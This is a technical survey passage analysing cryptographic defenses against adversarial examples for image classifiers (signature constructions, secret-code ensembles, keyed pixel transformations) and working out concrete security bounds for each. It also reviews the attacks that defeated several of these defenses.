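The union bound then limits adversarial risk to α plus the probability of a forgery. The reduction by Garg and colleagues turns the attacker into a forger that receives a verification key, draws an example x and requests one signature on it. The forger encodes the key, gives the assembled input to the attacker, and outputs the attacker's x′ and σ′. It runs the attacker once, and every win in the second case is a forgery, so the reduction loses no success probability.

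Garg and colleagues state the result asymptotically in Theorem 8, but the proof gives a concrete bound for every perturbation budget b up to e·n:

α ≤ AdvRisk(b, t) ≤ α + Forge(t′).

Forge(t′) is the highest probability with which an attacker running for time t′ can forge a signature after seeing one signed message. The time t′ is t plus the time needed to set up the game and answer the attacker's queries. If the attacker makes 2^30 queries and each takes 2^32 operations to answer, answering them adds 2^62 operations. That is about 0.05% of 2^73, the earlier estimate for the largest feasible attack.

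(At least one copy of the paper gives the general definition of computational robustness as a bound of R(n) negl(n), a product. A plus sign seems to be missing, because a product would force the risk toward zero even for a classifier with 5% ordinary error. The proof of Theorem 8 has the sum, α + negl(n).)

The reduction assumes that the forger can draw examples and run h efficiently. If it can't, the signature scheme has to remain secure even against attackers who are given those abilities. This seems a mild assumption for photographs, since having more of them should not help anyone forge signatures.

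If a signature scheme has 128-bit security, an attacker who performs 2^73 operations can forge a signature with probability at most 2^(-55). If α, the ordinary error of h, is 5%, adversarial risk is then at most 5% plus about 3 × 10^(-17). A far weaker scheme, with a forging probability of one in a million, would raise this bound only to 5.0001%. A longer key cannot reduce ordinary error, so an operator who wants a risk of 2.5% needs a more accurate h. An attacker who can choose from 14 independent examples has a 51% chance of finding one that h mislabels, without forging anything.

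### Short signatures and long keys

The other half of Theorem 8 concerns attackers with unlimited time. Such an attacker can look for an x′ that fools h within b changes and then search for a valid signature on x′, which takes at most ℓ further changes. With a budget of b + ℓ, it therefore succeeds at least as often as an unlimited attacker with budget b succeeds against h alone. The theorem guarantees a gap between the two kinds of attacker only when

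e·n ≥ b + ℓ.

To make the gap wide, Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of log λ. Such signatures exist if some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert. For a fixed b, the classifier asymptotically withstands a number of changes proportional to n from a computationally limited attacker, while an unlimited attacker needs a number of changes that grows only as a power of log n.

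At ordinary sizes, however, a short signature is easy to guess. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, so an attacker can try all 2^ℓ strings. Suppose the length is exactly (log₂ λ)², each message has one valid signature, and guessing is the best attack. The table shows the result for an attacker who can check 2^60 guesses, with α = 5%.

| Verification key (λ bits) | Signature (bits) | Chance of a forgery | Bound on adversarial risk |
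|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 49 | 1 | vacuous |
| 256 | 64 | 1/16 | 11.25% |
| 512 | 81 | 2^(-21) | 5.00005% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 2^(-40) | 5.0000000001% |

At λ = 256, trying every possible 64-bit signature takes at most about 2^64 checks. A single guess is right with probability λ^(-log λ), one of the negligible functions compared earlier. A 256-bit verification key can support 128-bit security, but not with a signature this short.

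A practical scheme avoids this problem with longer signatures. Ed25519, a common scheme, has 256-bit verification keys and 512-bit signatures. With ℓ = 512 and a code that corrects errors in 10% of the bits, the condition for a gap becomes n ≥ 5,120 + 10b. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which takes up 24,576 bits, the length of the encoded key depends on how an attacker fools h:

| Change that fools h | b | Encoded key (bits) |
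|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 24 | 5,360 |
| Ten pixels | 240 | 7,520 |
| Lowest bit of every color value | 3,072 | 35,840 |

In the last row, the encoded key is longer than the picture. The change would be invisible, since it shifts each color value by one step out of 255. The number of changed bits is a poor measure of how visible a change to a picture is, so a budget in bits excludes many attacks that a person would not notice.

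The choice of signature scheme matters even more than b. Lamport's one-time signatures require little more than a one-way function, and one signature per key is enough here. At the usual setting, each signature takes 65,536 bits, so the encoded key would need at least 655,360 bits. These figures somewhat underestimate the unlimited attacker, because a new signature matches the old one in about half its bits by chance. Replacing a 512-bit signature therefore takes about 256 changes on average.

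The gap has no practical use for an operator. It only shows that the protection comes from the attacker's limited computing time, and the upper bound α + Forge(t′) holds without it. A 256-bit key encoded in 1,000 bits, with a code that corrects errors in up to 10% of them, already protects against any 100 changed bits.

### When the budget is unrealistic

The proof relies on the perturbation budget to stop attackers from replacing the key. For photographs, researchers justify a small budget by requiring that the altered image look the same to a person. That reason does not apply to σ and [vk], which only machines read.

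*Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for road signs that carry an infrared code for self-driving cars. It protects the code with error correction alone. If an attacker changes fewer symbols than half the minimum distance between two codewords, the car recovers the correct message, regardless of the attacker's computing power. But people can't see or interpret the code, so nothing forces an attacker to keep the changes small. The paper therefore adds a randomized detector that uses the number of errors the decoder had to correct and is designed for attackers who know how it works.

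Construction 7 fails completely against large changes. An attacker can generate its own key pair, sign an x′ that fools h, and replace [vk] with the encoding of its own verification key. The classifier then accepts x′, even though the attacker hasn't forged a signature. With n = 5,120 and e = 10%, two unrelated encoded keys typically differ in about 2,560 bits. The decoder tolerates 512 errors, so after about 2,050 changes it returns the attacker's key. The theorem covers up to 512 changes in total, but an attacker who can make somewhat more than 2,050, enough to change x and σ as well, succeeds almost at once.

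The single-key version that Garg and colleagues rejected doesn't have this weakness, because the classifier stores the verification key and an attacker can't replace it. It would be the better design for an operator who controls the source of the inputs, such as a camera that signs its pictures. The theoretical objections to it concern what counts as a learning problem, not security. It would still need protection against an attacker who swaps in a different picture that has a genuine signature.

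Both versions also reject harmless changes. If each bit of the input flips by accident with probability 10^(-5), a CIFAR-10 picture or its signature changes about 22% of the time, and the classifier abstains. These abstentions don't count as errors in the game, where honest inputs arrive intact. Encoding x with an error-correcting code would solve the problem, but the decoder would also undo small deliberate changes, including those of an unlimited attacker. That would make the signature unnecessary and remove the gap that the construction is meant to demonstrate.

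### A classifier that never abstains

For applications that can't use ⋆, Garg and colleagues give a second design, Construction 13, in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1. Each input consists of an encoded string [x], an encoded verification key [vk], and n copies of a string σ, which is a valid signature on x if the label is 1 and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. Half the inputs have each label. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is a valid signature, and 0 otherwise, so it makes no errors on honest inputs.

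An attacker with a budget of e·n changes cannot alter the decoded x or the decoded key. It also cannot change the output from 1 to 0, because that requires damaging all n copies, which takes at least n changes. The attacker can therefore succeed only on inputs with label 0, where changing the output to 1 requires forging a valid signature on x, so adversarial risk is at most Forge(t′)/2. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature and write it over one copy, using at most ℓ changes. This always works on inputs with label 0, so the risk rises to 1/2, the same as random guessing.

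The repetition makes the inputs very long. With 512-bit signatures and a code that corrects 10% of errors, a gap requires n ≥ 5,120, and each input is then 2n + 512n bits long, or about 329 kilobytes. Most of the copies are unnecessary. An attacker limited to 512 changes can damage at most 512 copies, so 513 copies would be enough, reducing the input to about 34 kilobytes.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) gives a later design that avoids both repetition and abstaining. Each input contains its label and a signature on the label, protected by a list-decodable code. The code's decoder lists every message whose encoding is close to the damaged one. The correct label is still on the list, and the classifier can identify it by its signature. The input also contains a second, hidden copy of the label, which a classifier can read only if it has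 stored a long string. A constant number of parameters is enough against polynomial-time attackers, but a model facing computationally unlimited attackers needs at least on the order of a chosen polynomial in λ.

The example exponents in that theorem show how far an asymptotic statement can be from giving usable sizes. They set the input length to λ^0.1 and the larger parameter count to λ^5, up to constant factors. At λ = 128, the parameter count is about 34 billion, but the input is less than two bits long. An input of 1,000 bits would require λ = 10^30. The theorem also allows other exponents that would give more sensible sizes.

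### From robustness back to hard problems

Both constructions rely on signatures being hard to forge. Theorem 18 shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If a classifier is noticeably safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true.

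Suppose efficient attackers win with probability at most α and unlimited ones with probability at least β, and let g = β − α. Garg and colleagues use the classifier to produce hard formulas in three steps, provided that examples are easy to generate and distances are easy to check.

1. Train a classifier h, draw a test example (x, y), and write the statement "some x′ within distance b of x has h(x′) ≠ y" as a formula. A solution to the formula is an adversarial example. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most α.
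2. Combine n/g² such formulas into one that requires solutions to a fraction of them halfway between α and β. The combined formula has a solution except with probability e^(-n/4), and efficient algorithms solve it with probability at most 1 − g/3.
3. Combine 2n/g of the results into one that requires solutions to all of them. Efficient algorithms now succeed with only negligible probability.

Steps 2 and 3 use hardness amplification, which turns a somewhat hard problem into a very hard one by requiring many solutions at once. For n = 1,024 and g = 1/2, each step combines 4,096 formulas, so the final formula contains about 16.8 million of the original formulas. Each original formula has its own newly trained classifier, unless the theorem is applied to one fixed classifier.

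The loss in the attacker's size is a greater obstacle. *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (Holenstein and Schoenebeck, 2010) gives a reduction that starts from a circuit whose probability of solving k puzzles together is η higher than independent attempts would achieve. The reduction turns it into a circuit that solves a single puzzle more often than the hardness assumption allows, but is larger by a factor of up to (6k/η) log(6k/η). With k = 4,096 and η = 2^(-40), that factor is about 2^60. A classifier that resists attackers of 2^100 gates would then yield formulas that are provably hard only for circuits of up to about 2^40 gates, which an ordinary computer can easily run.

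Merging steps 2 and 3 of the proof doesn't help much. Holenstein and Schoenebeck's theorem allows the merge because it also covers puzzles that require only some fraction of the solutions. Then 222 formulas are enough to bring the error probabilities down to about 2^(-40) when α is close to 0 and β = 1/2, as in Construction 13, but the loss is still about 2^56.

Most of that loss is the factor 1/η = 2^40, which reductions of this kind can't avoid. *Counterexamples to Hardness Amplification Beyond Negligible* (Dodis, Jain and colleagues, 2012) explains that a reduction gets no useful information from an attacker until the attacker succeeds, so if the attacker succeeds with probability η, the reduction has to run it about 1/η times. *Lower bounds on the query complexity of non-uniform and adaptive reductions* (Artemenko and Shaltiel, 2011) proves a similar limit for amplifying the hardness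 of functions, where general-purpose reductions need at least 1/(100η) runs, even with helpful advice about the attacker.

The loss may also reflect a real weakness. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Dodis and colleagues construct signature schemes and one-way functions for which adding copies eventually stops improving security. For any negligible function chosen in advance, they can build an example in which an attacker breaks all the copies at once with probability given by that function, however many copies there are.

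Theorem 18 still holds as a theoretical result. If someone found a way to solve typical NP problems efficiently, no classifier that meets the theorem's conditions could benefit noticeably from limits on the attacker's time. But we can conclude little from the theorem about any particular classifier at a practical size.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether such a gap also implies the existence of one-way functions. The difficulty is that the procedure above produces formulas without their solutions, whereas a one-way function f makes it easy to produce a problem together with its solution, by choosing x and then computing f(x). *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) answers a related question for a different game, showing that any learning task on which one attack fools every resource-limited defender implies a cryptographic primitive.

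### Is the form of the bound a matter of style?

In Remark 4, Garg and colleagues say that their definition could drop the negligible term and require adversarial risk to be at most R(n). They consider both forms equally valid, but keep the term because it usually comes up in reductions and makes theorems simpler to state.

This is nearly right for Construction 7. The proof gives an explicit reduction with almost no loss, so a reader can replace "negligible" with Forge(t′) and get a number. When α is 5% and the signature scheme is good, the two forms of the bound also give practically the same total.

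For Construction 13, the negligible term can't be dropped. Theorem 14 states that the classifier is computationally robust "with risk at most 0", but an attacker can write a random string over one of the copies, and that string is a valid signature with probability at least 2^(-ℓ). Half the inputs have label 0, so adversarial risk is at least 2^(-(ℓ+1)). This is far too small to matter for 512-bit signatures, but a concrete version of the theorem must still replace 0 with a positive number that depends on the signature scheme and the attacker's running time.

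The asymptotic form also doesn't specify the degree of the polynomial, so it doesn't show which attackers the bound covers at a given n. Theorem 8 holds for attackers of size n^3 and of size n^10. At n = 5,120, against a signature scheme with 128-bit security, the smaller attacker has almost no chance of forging a signature, while the larger one, with about 2^123 gates, could have a chance as high as 1 in 32.

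The asymptotic statement also does not distinguish between good and bad choices of signature length. A family of schemes with (log₂ λ)²-bit signatures can satisfy Theorem 8 even though its 49-bit signatures at λ = 128 offer no real protection. An author can treat the choice between asymptotic and concrete statements as a matter of style only after working out the concrete bound.

### Artificial tasks and natural ones

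Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that suitable tasks exist, and that critics might call the phenomenon ad hoc. Construction 7 can start from a natural task such as image classification, but it changes the task by adding a signature and a key to every picture. In Construction 13, the label only records whether a signature is valid. Theorem 8 also concerns one particular classifier, and another classifier for the same task might resist even attackers with unlimited computing power. To rule out efficient learners that would find such a classifier, Garg and colleagues start from tasks that are hard to learn robustly, such as those in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019).

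Garg and colleagues give two reasons to hope for more natural examples. First, a long input can be altered in exponentially many ways, which in cryptography often means that searching is hard. Second, some trained classifiers seem to resist the known attacks, although nobody has proved that no adversarial examples exist. They suggest that certificates against attackers with limited computing time might give better bounds for such classifiers than today's certificates, which cover attackers with unlimited computing time.

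The first reason is weak, because a search can be easy even when the search space is large. Etesami and colleagues prove that on product distributions, attackers who choose all their queries in advance need exponentially many, but their algorithm uses earlier answers to choose later queries and finishes in polynomial time. The second reason depends on nobody having found a better attack yet, so a new attack could invalidate it.

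Attaching cryptography to a task can also help the attacker. Gluch and colleagues show how to convert any classification task into one that no efficient defender can protect. Every natural input comes with a public key and an encryption of the bit 0, and the true label is the original label, flipped if the encrypted bit is 1. The attacker replaces a natural input's ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit. An efficient defender without the decryption key can't tell the new ciphertext from the old one, so it mislabels about half of the attacker's inputs and can't detect them. The original task could be the one that Garg and colleagues protect with signatures, so neither construction shows whether the unmodified task is easy or hard to defend.

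Later papers have not settled the question for natural tasks. In 2022, Garg and colleagues wrote that it was still open whether effects like the one in their theorem occur in real-world problems. They noted that the same limitation applies to most earlier results of this kind, including the signature construction. Gluch and colleagues' either-or theorem also leaves the question open, because its proof doesn't show whether image classification has a defense or a transferable attack.

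## Image classifiers with secret randomness

The defense in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, by Shi, Hsu and Bishop, keeps part of the classifier's training secret and, unlike the signature construction, doesn't change the pictures. It builds on an old method that splits a many-class problem into several two-way problems. The defender splits the classes into two groups, trains a network to tell the groups apart, and repeats this with other splits. If the splits are random and secret, an attacker doesn't know which boundaries a perturbed picture has to cross.

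### How the ensemble works

Let N be the number of classes and M the number of two-way classifiers.

1. The defender fills a secret table of N rows and M columns with random signs, +1 or −1.
2. For each column j, the defender relabels every training picture with its class's sign in that column and trains a network f_j to predict the sign. In one column, cats, ships and frogs might be +1 and the other seven classes −1.
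3. To classify a picture, the ensemble collects the M predicted signs and compares them with the rows of the table. The row for a class is called its codeword.
4. If the nearest codeword differs from the predictions in fewer than Mr places, the ensemble outputs that class. Otherwise it abstains. The threshold r is a small fraction, such as 0.05.

The key has NM bits, which is 1,000 bits for ten classes and 100 classifiers. The attacker knows the training data and the training algorithm but sees only the final label. Two random codewords of length 100 differ in about 50 places, and with r = 0.05 the ensemble tolerates at most four mismatches. To get a cat classified as a frog, the attacker has to change nearly all the signs where the two codewords differ, without knowing which signs those are.

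A small r makes attacks harder but also makes the ensemble abstain on non-adversarial pictures. If each classifier errs independently on 3% of these pictures, an ensemble of 100 with r = 0.05 abstains on about 18% of them. Adding classifiers would solve this if the errors were independent, but many networks tend to misclassify the same blurry pictures. Shi and colleagues also point out that the usual robust training suits their scheme poorly, because it lowers ordinary accuracy and so requires a larger r.

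Keeping the table secret matters. An earlier defense also used codewords and an ensemble but did not rely on a secret table. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that a modified gradient attack with full access to the model significantly reduced the defense's robustness.

### From one classifier to the ensemble

The proof starts from an assumption about a single two-way classifier, built from a random split that puts a picture's class y and a target class t on opposite sides. The attacker must choose a perturbation without access to this classifier. Let δ be the probability that the perturbation fails to flip the classifier's output. The proof assumes that δ can't be too small, whichever allowed perturbation the attacker picks.

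Suppose δ is at least 0.3. In about half of the ensemble's columns, y and t have the same sign, so the attacker doesn't need to change those outputs. The attacker has to flip the outputs in the other half, and at least 30% of those flips fail. On average, at least 15 of 100 outputs disagree with the codeword for t, but the attack fails if more than four do. It therefore succeeds only if the secret table is unusually favorable to the attacker.

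Theorem 4 makes this precise. Suppose an attacker submits q queries in a single batch, reads the answers, and then fools the ensemble with probability ε. The theorem converts this attacker into a procedure that finds a perturbation for a single random classifier with failure rate

δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε)/(2M))).

The procedure works except with probability at most

4Nq × √((1 − r)/(2πMr)) × 2^(−M(1 − H(r))),

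where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). This second expression is the query term, which limits how much the answers reveal about the table. Solving the first inequality for ε gives the main term, valid when r is below δ/2:

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The game starts from a picture that the ensemble already labels correctly, so ordinary errors come on top of ε.

The reduction has to attack a classifier that it can't query, using an attacker that queries a whole ensemble. It trains M − 1 random classifiers and answers the queries with those. This works as long as the missing classifier would not have changed any answer, and the query term covers the chance that it would have. The same argument, applied to each column in turn, is meant to show that the chosen perturbation doesn't depend on the table. The number of mismatches with the codeword for t then behaves like the number of heads in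 M tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that such a count strays far from its average, gives the exponential.

### Numbers for ten classes

With N = 10, r = 0.05, δ = 0.3, q = 10^6 and 100 classifiers, the query term is about 2^(-49), small enough to ignore. The main term is e^(-2), about 0.135, so the theorem does not rule out an attacker who succeeds more than one time in eight, even with a 1,000-bit key. The key's length affects the main term only through M. With 1,000 classifiers, the main term falls to about 2 × 10^(-9). Reducing it to 2^(-128) takes about 4,440 classifiers, all of which have to run on every picture.

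These figures use the bounds as stated, and each bound omits a factor that appears in its proof:

- Lemma A.3 adds up the attacker's chances over all N − 1 wrong classes, but the final formula counts only one. Restoring the factor of 9 raises the bound for 100 classifiers from 0.135 to 1.2, which is vacuous.
- The proof of Theorem 4 applies the leakage argument to each of the M columns, which multiplies the query term by M. For 100 classifiers it rises from 2^(-49) to 2^(-42), which is still negligible.

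The missing 9 matters less than it seems, because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose here. The exact probability of at most four mismatches in 100, when each has probability 0.15, is about 0.0004.

| Classifiers (M) | Main term as stated | With the factor of 9 | Exact probability, with the factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.135 | vacuous | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^(-9) | 2 × 10^(-8) | 2 × 10^(-23) |
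| Needed for 2^(-128) | 4,440 | 4,550 | 1,720 |

With the exact calculation, 100 classifiers give a usable bound against an attacker who makes no queries, and the number needed for a bound of 2^(-128) drops by more than half.

### What the queries reveal

The main term doesn't contain q, but a simple attack shows that it should. The attacker can submit a million perturbed versions of the same picture in one batch and keep any that the ensemble mislabels. The theorem allows this because no query depends on an earlier answer. With 100 classifiers, each version is mislabeled with probability at most about 0.004, so the union bound gives no guarantee beyond about 260 versions. Keeping the total risk at 2^(-128) for a million versions takes about 2,000 classifiers.

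The query term should have accounted for this attack, but its proof assumes that the M predicted signs are coin flips unrelated to any codeword. This assumption is reasonable for a picture of random noise, on which the ensemble almost always abstains. But the predictions for a picture of a cat are close to the codeword for "cat", and an attacker can blur the picture until the ensemble is about to abstain. If each of 100 classifiers independently disagrees with that codeword 5% of the time, there is an 18% chance that a given classifier's vote alone decides whether the ensemble answers. According to the lemma, the chance is about 2^(-69) per query.

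The exponential bound also needs the columns to be independent once the attacker has seen the answers, and the lemma doesn't establish that. Even if no single column affects the answers, the answers can still depend on the table as a whole, just as an election result depends on all the votes although one vote rarely decides it. The figure of 2,000 classifiers therefore applies to attackers who only test candidates, not to those who use the answers more cleverly.

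The theorem also covers only a single batch of queries, not the several adaptive rounds that Shi and colleagues allow their attacker. An operator could enforce this restriction only by withholding every answer until the user's last query had arrived, not by capping q. Withholding answers this way would rule out most ordinary uses of a classifier.

### An assumption that is asymptotic in the number of classes

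The calculations above assume δ = 0.3. The formal assumption is that for every constant c > 0 there is some N₀ such that δ is at least 1/N^c whenever the number of classes N is at least N₀. The security parameter is therefore the number of classes, which a defender can't increase. For CIFAR-10, N = 10, so 1/N^c is 0.32 for c = 1/2 and 0.01 for c = 2, but the assumption doesn't specify N₀, so ten classes may be too few for either bound to apply. With r = 0.05, the main term is vacuous unless δ exceeds 0.1.

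The asymptotic version also requires r to shrink in proportion to 1/N. A threshold of 0.05 for ten classes would become 0.0005 for a thousand. Since r has to exceed the error rate of the individual classifiers, each one would have to mislabel fewer than one honest picture in 2,000.

With only ten classes, the secret also hides less than its length suggests. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible columns, but swapping +1 and −1 throughout a column changes nothing, which leaves 512 different splits, including a useless one that puts every class on the same side. The training data and algorithm are public, so an attacker can train all 511 remaining classifiers. The order of the columns doesn't matter, so the 1,000-bit key for 100 classifiers selects among only about 2^388 different ensembles. The attacker doesn't know which classifiers the defender drew, but can look for a perturbation that flips most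 of the 256 classifiers separating y from t. Such a perturbation, if it exists, probably works on the defender's selection too.

The assumption states that no such perturbation exists, whatever the attacker's computing power. For ten classes, it is therefore close to an ordinary robustness claim about the average of 511 known networks. The proof does not base that claim on the hardness of a problem such as forging a signature, so the only support for it comes from experiments on trained networks.

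### The tests on CIFAR-10

Shi and colleagues trained 40 random two-way classifiers on CIFAR-10. They computed perturbations on a separate, ordinary ten-class network, changing each color value by at most 8 out of 255, and counted how often these perturbations flipped the random classifiers' outputs. They used two attacks, projected gradient descent and a variant with momentum, which both repeatedly adjust the picture in the direction that most increases the network's error.

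For most pairs of classes, enough classifiers kept their output for the assumption to look plausible. The exception was when the target was "frog": many test pictures could be pushed toward "frog" on nearly all the random classifiers, and pictures of deer were the easiest to push. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs look so different from the other nine classes that each network learns a kind of frog detector, whichever classes are on the frogs' side of the split.

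One weak target is a serious problem, because the attacker chooses the target and pictures from all nine other classes are exposed. Adding classifiers can make the problem worse. Suppose a perturbation toward "frog" fails on only 5% of the classifiers that separate "frog" from the picture's true class, and doesn't change the outputs of the others. On average, 2.5% of the outputs then disagree with the codeword for "frog", below the 5% threshold. The attack succeeds about 89% of the time against 100 classifiers and almost always against 1,000.

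The tests also estimate δ only roughly. Only splits that separate y from t count, about 20 of the 40 for each pair of classes. If a perturbation fails on 6 of 20 classifiers, the best estimate of δ is 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.54. For 1,000 classifiers, the main term as stated is about 0.8 at the lower end of that interval and about 10^(-42) at the upper end. A tester needs at least 5 failures in 20 even to conclude with 95% confidence that δ exceeds 0.1, the minimum for any guarantee at r = 0.05.

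Training all 511 classifiers, about 13 times as many as the experiment used, would remove this uncertainty. A tester could then compute δ exactly for any given perturbation, provided that training on the same split always gives the same network. Random starting weights would add variation that the theorem doesn't use.

The assumption covers all perturbations, but even a larger sample would measure only those that someone tried. Both attacks worked on a single ordinary network and ignored the random splits. An attacker who knows the design would train many splits and optimize one perturbation against all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied the same idea to a defense that randomly resizes and pads each picture. The defense's designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and their own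 strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate. Averaging over the random choices lowered its accuracy to 0.0%.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the full ensemble on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained an imitation of the ensemble over ten rounds of queries, more than the theorem covers, and the ensemble resisted the attack well when r was small. However, the imitation was only a two-layer network, and they used a single step on it to compute the perturbation. The score also counts abstaining on an attacked picture as a success, and an ensemble with a small r abstains often.

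### Scrambling pictures with a secret key

A larger group of defenses uses a single classifier and transforms each picture under a secret key before classifying it. The defender trains the network on transformed pictures, so it works only with the right key. None of the schemes below has a security reduction.

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) rearrange the 784 pixels of each MNIST picture in one fixed, secret order. Their attacks caused error rates of 92% to 100% on undefended networks and 9% to 18% on networks trained with the secret order. They argue that a key as long as the picture is practically infeasible to guess.

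Guessing the secret pixel order is infeasible because there are 784! possible orders, or about 2^6,413. Specifying one takes about 6,413 bits. If the defender generates the order from a shorter random seed, the number of possible seeds limits how many guesses an attacker needs.

The number of keys sets only an upper limit on security. An attacker who can recognize the right key never needs more trials than there are keys, but may need far fewer. The simplest substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, about 2^88, yet newspaper readers solve it as a puzzle using letter frequencies. A security bound has to cover every method of attack, including attacks that never search for the key.

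The key in the pixel scheme provably adds no protection if every unit in the network's first layer is connected to every pixel and the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Rearranging the pixels before training then only rearranges the network's weights, so the protected classifier behaves exactly like an ordinary classifier trained from a different random start. Attacks transfer to it as often as they transfer between ordinary classifiers, despite the 6,413-bit key. Taran and colleagues used networks that, unlike this one, depend on which pixels are neighbors, so the rearrangement had some effect, but the number of keys doesn't measure how much.

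Later schemes scramble small blocks of pixels to preserve accuracy on larger pictures. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) divides each CIFAR-10 picture into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and transforms every block in the same way. Each block holds 48 values, three color values per pixel. One version shuffles these values, which allows 48! keys, or about 2^203. Another inverts half of them, turning dark into light, which allows about 3.2 × 10^13 keys, or 2^45.

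They then tested the inverting version against an attacker who has the network's weights but not the key. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if it makes the network label a batch of 128 pictures more accurately. Ten passes over all pairs of entries take 11,280 trials, or about 2^13.5. Perturbations computed with the resulting key succeeded 77.76% of the time, compared with 3.82% for keys found by random search.

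This works because a partly correct key gives a partly accurate network, so the attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer. With a good cipher such as AES, decrypting a message with a key that has one wrong bit gives what looks like random noise. The same search had a success rate of only 3.70% against the shuffling version, which AprilPyone and Kiya took as evidence that shuffling was resistant.

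### Attacks that ignore the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the shuffling version without searching for the key among its 2^203 possibilities. Their attacker also has the trained network's weights. The attacker puts a trainable component in front of the network, in place of the secret shuffle, and trains only that component on public pictures until the whole system labels them correctly. The attacker can then compute perturbations on this substitute and send the perturbed pictures to the real classifier. The classifier was 96.98% accurate on unmodified pictures and 0.00% accurate under this attack.

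Rusu and colleagues also designed a more complicated transformation with a 64-bit key. For each picture, they fit a small network that reproduces its colors, starting from secret random weights, and the classifier takes that network's internal values as input. Their own attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93% to about 35% when each color value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. They also tried 100,000 random keys, of which the best gave 57% accuracy and the average around 30%. That average is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so even wrong keys preserve some of the information the classifier uses. They do not claim that the defense is robust.

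An attacker who can query the classifier doesn't need the weights either. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, shuffled blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which allows about 2^6,259 keys. The model was 93.78% accurate on CIFAR-10 against a gradient attack that didn't use the key. Square Attack, which submits altered pictures and keeps the changes that help the attack, reduced its accuracy to 0.43%. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret transformation because the server applies it to every query.

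Their remedy is to train four models with different keys and average the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. This raised accuracy to 76.50% under Square Attack and to 76.29% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. But four models allow only five such selections, so an attacker could submit each picture several times and average the answers, which the standard version of AutoAttack does not do.

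*Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) had already combined several keyed channels in one classifier and supported the design with experiments. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) came closer to cryptographic practice by defining a formal game between attacker and classifier. The paper used this game to measure attacks on three defenses that add fresh randomness to each input. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three, though more randomness forced them to take more steps or make larger changes to the input.

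Tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, give the clearest evidence that the number of keys is a poor guide to security. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) adapts an existing network to block shuffling, either by retraining all its weights or by using LoRA, which trains small added components amounting to about 1.6% of the parameters. The attacker guesses a key, trains a substitute with it, and transfers perturbations of up to 4 steps out of 255. The table gives the accuracy under this attack.

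| Block size (pixels) | Possible keys | All weights retrained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2^203 | 81.45% | 51.56% |
| 8 × 8 | 2^1,184 | 80.68% | 7.62% |
| 16 × 16 | 2^6,259 | 79.58% | 0.73% |

Among the models trained with LoRA, those with the most keys are the easiest to fool. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA training doesn't fully capture the secret transformation. The fully retrained models do much better, but this attacker never queries the protected model, so the result doesn't rule out a collapse like the one under Square Attack.

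Researchers are still proposing keyed transformations. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) scale each pixel's brightness to a whole number, then round it up or down to a neighboring prime depending on a secret bit for that pixel. A detector then compares how an image relates to its neighbors in the transformed space and in a neural network's internal space. The paper reports strong detection rates, including against attackers who adapt to the defense. It also proves theorems about the distances involved, but these don't show that evading the detector requires solving a hard problem.

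Two of the results are narrower than they may appear. The first guarantees that the rounding absorbs sufficiently small changes. With brightness scaled to 10,000 levels, the limit is 0.0018 of the full range, which is less than the smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit pixel (1/255, or about 0.0039). Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that most attacks exceed the limit and rely on the detector to notice them. The second result bounds the probability that two different pictures become identical after rounding. For CIFAR-10 pictures with uniformly random pixels, the bound is about 10^(-7,507). That figure applies to two pictures drawn independently, whereas an attacker starts from the original and changes each pixel only slightly.

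## Bloom filters with a secret key

A Bloom filter is a much simpler classifier than an image classifier, and a secret key gives it a security bound that an operator can calculate. None of the keyed image transformations has a security reduction, so nobody can quantify how much security the key adds to them.

A Bloom filter, proposed by Burton Bloom in 1970, stores a set S approximately and classifies any element as inside or outside the set. It never rejects a member of S, but it can accept an element that isn't in S, which is called a false positive. Allowing these errors lets it use less memory than a list of the members. Browsers have used Bloom filters to recognize malicious web addresses, and databases use them to avoid needless disk reads.

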